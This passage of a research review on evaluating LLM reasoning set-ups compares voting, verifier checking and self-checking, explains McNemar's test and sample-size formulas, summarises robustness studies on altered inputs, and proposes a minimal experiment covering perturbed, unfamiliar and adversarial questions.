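Mirzaei also compared having the model pick from eight answers with having a program count votes among the same eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0 percent by picking and 69.3 percent by vote counting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1 to 2 points and not statistically significant.

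Another method, Reflexion, retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer right, so it never retried. Its score therefore doesn't measure whether retrying helps, and readers would miss this if a study didn't report the number of retries.

These models are small and old, and they check their own work. Other checkers can do better. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained as a checker helped Qwen3-32B reach 77 percent on the 2025 AIME, using three-quarters as many tokens as voting.

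"Equal compute" can mean several things. The checking system in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) wrote 44,761 tokens and read 71,628 for an average problem, while a single ordinary answer took 5,284 written and 795 read. Matching the tokens written gives voting 8 attempts, and matching written and read tokens together gives it 19. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers that the system certified were right, compared with 29 of 35 for voting, an advantage of less than two answers in 35.

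Voting can also be a weak baseline on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA. If a model gives the right answer in 30 percent of single attempts and the same wrong answer in 40 percent, a vote over many attempts will almost never pick the right one. A fair comparison should therefore include a single plain answer as well as the vote.

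### McNemar's test and the number of questions

Two set-ups that answer the same questions will agree on most of them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that questions both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If the first set-up alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the statistic is

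χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the set-ups are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. When there are few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For small differences it is approximately

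N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which the set-ups disagree and δ is the difference in accuracy to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect 3 points when 10 percent of pairs disagree, N is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870 questions. About 87 of those would be disagreements, split roughly 57 to 30. Detecting half the difference would take four times as many questions.

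Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples wastes information. Kotawala compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions. People can also get the wrong sample size from common calculators. For accuracies of 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028, but a shortcut that people may use with three of the five tools examined gives 515.

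Many experiments are too small to find modest effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares 27 combinations of instructions on 164 programming problems. If two set-ups had different outcomes on 10 percent of the problems, a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more.

A difference-in-differences (DiD) needs even more questions because it combines two comparisons, each with its own disagreements. If each comparison has disagreements on 10 percent of questions, and the disagreements in one are independent of those in the other, detecting a 3-point DiD takes about 1,740 questions.

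### Studies of altered inputs

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered spreadsheets and other data files in two ways. In 1,205 tasks, the change makes the question unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column or giving two different columns the same heading. In the other 1,135, the change leaves the answer the same, for example by reordering the rows or splitting the table into several.

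On the unanswerable tasks, models scored 1 for a justified refusal, 0.5 for detecting the problem but answering anyway, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the eight models, at 24.2 percent. Models were far better at detecting missing information than conflicting information (16.5 against 0.5 percent). On the answerable tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 did best, failing 9.1 percent of the altered versions of questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2 percent. A fair test needs both kinds of task, because a model that refused everything could score well on the unanswerable tasks if it gave the right reasons, but would fail all the answerable ones.

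TrustDABench also shows how the choice of measure can change a ranking. On one of its two datasets, Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 34.9 percent of the altered versions of questions it had solved, about twice GPT-5.5's 17.0 percent. As a share of all questions, Qwen lost less than GPT-5.5 (8.1 points against 9.2) because it had solved fewer questions originally. Both measures count only losses and don't subtract the failures that would occur if the original questions were rerun, so they probably overstate the effect of the edits. Every model worked by writing and running code, so the study doesn't compare set-ups.

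Two studies compare running code with answering in text. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, gave five models algebra problems as a story, an equation and a description of the equation in words. The models either answered directly or wrote a program for software to run. Writing code didn't consistently narrow the gap between a model's results on its best and worst versions of the problems, and Llama-3.3-70B's gap widened. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with code came from breaking the output rules, not from wrong mathematics. The comparison also changes how much reasoning the models can write out, since direct answers could include no working, while a program can contain intermediate steps.

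Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on new names and numbers is fairer because it allowed written reasoning in the text condition. Relative to chain-of-thought prompting, the difference-in-differences (DiD) was −0.4 points for a single program and −0.1 for code in several steps. With 1,000 pairs of problems, the first figure has a margin of error of about ±1.6 points, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either code or chain-of-thought for robustness. Kutakh's own test found no significant difference, but, as Kutakh acknowledges, it wrongly treated the methods as independent groups even though they were tested on the same problems.

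Chun and Elkins have the closest comparison for schemas. Eight models decided the same cases in JSON or in free text, after either an emotional story or a neutral passage. The emotional story lowered the approval rate by 0.5 points in JSON and 0.8 points in free text. The intervals around these figures are wide enough that the study could have missed a difference of almost 5 points between the two effects (the DiD). The stories had almost no effect in either format, so there was little harm for a schema to prevent. In a separate test that didn't compare formats, an instruction to approve regardless raised approvals by 47 to 70 points in seven of the eight models.

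### A stronger checker on altered problems

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested voting and checking on original and altered mathematics problems in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Each altered problem has one changed condition and a new answer. In about half of them, the method that solves the original also no longer works. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each problem four times. When the answers differed, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged them, either by filling in a detailed checklist or by reasoning freely.

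The table shows how many points each kind of checking added to the accuracy of a majority vote. The figures for altered problems are calculated from the published totals.

| Problems | Checklist: original | Altered | DiD | Free reasoning: original | Altered | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 6.2 | +2.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | +2.2 |
| MATH-500 | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| JEEBench (Indian entrance exam) | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.3 | 13.2 | 12.2 | −1.0 |

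Checking by the larger model helped everywhere but did not clearly make the system more robust. The strongest evidence that it did comes from the GSM8K problems where the original method stops working. Voting lost 11.5 points on these, while the checklist lost 6.9. But the researchers had also used gpt-oss-120b to help select the altered problems, accepting only those it solved correctly. They did not filter the original problems this way, so the selection probably inflates the DiD.

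A checker needs strong evidence to overrule a vote. On a sample of GSM8K problems, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8 percent of the time, and answers with one vote were right 9.7 percent of the time. To justify choosing an answer with one vote over one with three, a checker has to accept right answers at least 32 times as often as wrong ones. The ratio was 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b but only 1.6 for the small models checking their own answers, and self-checking lowered accuracy on all three sets.

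Agrawal and colleagues did not test a vote that used as many tokens as the checker, but their results suggest that it would be less accurate. On MATH-500, the checker's free reasoning increased token use by about half, enough for two more attempts. The fourth attempt added 1.4 points, so two more would probably add less than 3, while the checker added 9.6. Agrawal and colleagues also did not have gpt-oss-120b solve the original problems on its own. If it did better that way, there would be little reason to use it to choose among a weaker model's answers.

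### The smallest experiment that would fill the grid

None of these studies compares all three set-ups on all four kinds of input, and none measures whether cited sources support the answers. An experiment that did both would need one model and two sets of 1,000 questions with source passages, one from the field the system was built for and one from another field.

1. **Inputs.** Each familiar question appears in its clean form twice, once with a perturbation and once with an attack. Each unfamiliar question appears as written and reworded. People check that the edits preserve the right answer.
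2. **Set-ups.** The model answers every input with plain prompting, with a schema and with a checker, using the same reasoning allowance. It can always abstain, and it must cite a sentence for every answer it gives. A majority vote with plain prompting uses as many tokens as the checker.
3. **Attacks.** The experimenters search for attacks on each set-up separately, with the same number of attempts, because a wording that defeats plain prompting may not get past a checker.
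4. **Scoring.** A program scores correctness by a strict and a lenient rule and counts flips, including those between the two clean runs. People who don't know which set-up produced an answer judge whether the citation supports it.

This requires 18,000 answers, plus the extra votes and the search for attacks. There are six main comparisons, because the schema and the checker each have a DiD for perturbed, unfamiliar and adversarial questions. If 10 percent of pairs disagree, about 970 questions in each set are enough to detect a DiD of 5 points, even with a stricter significance level to allow for six tests. Attacks would probably cause more disagreement, so the adversarial comparisons could reliably detect only larger differences.
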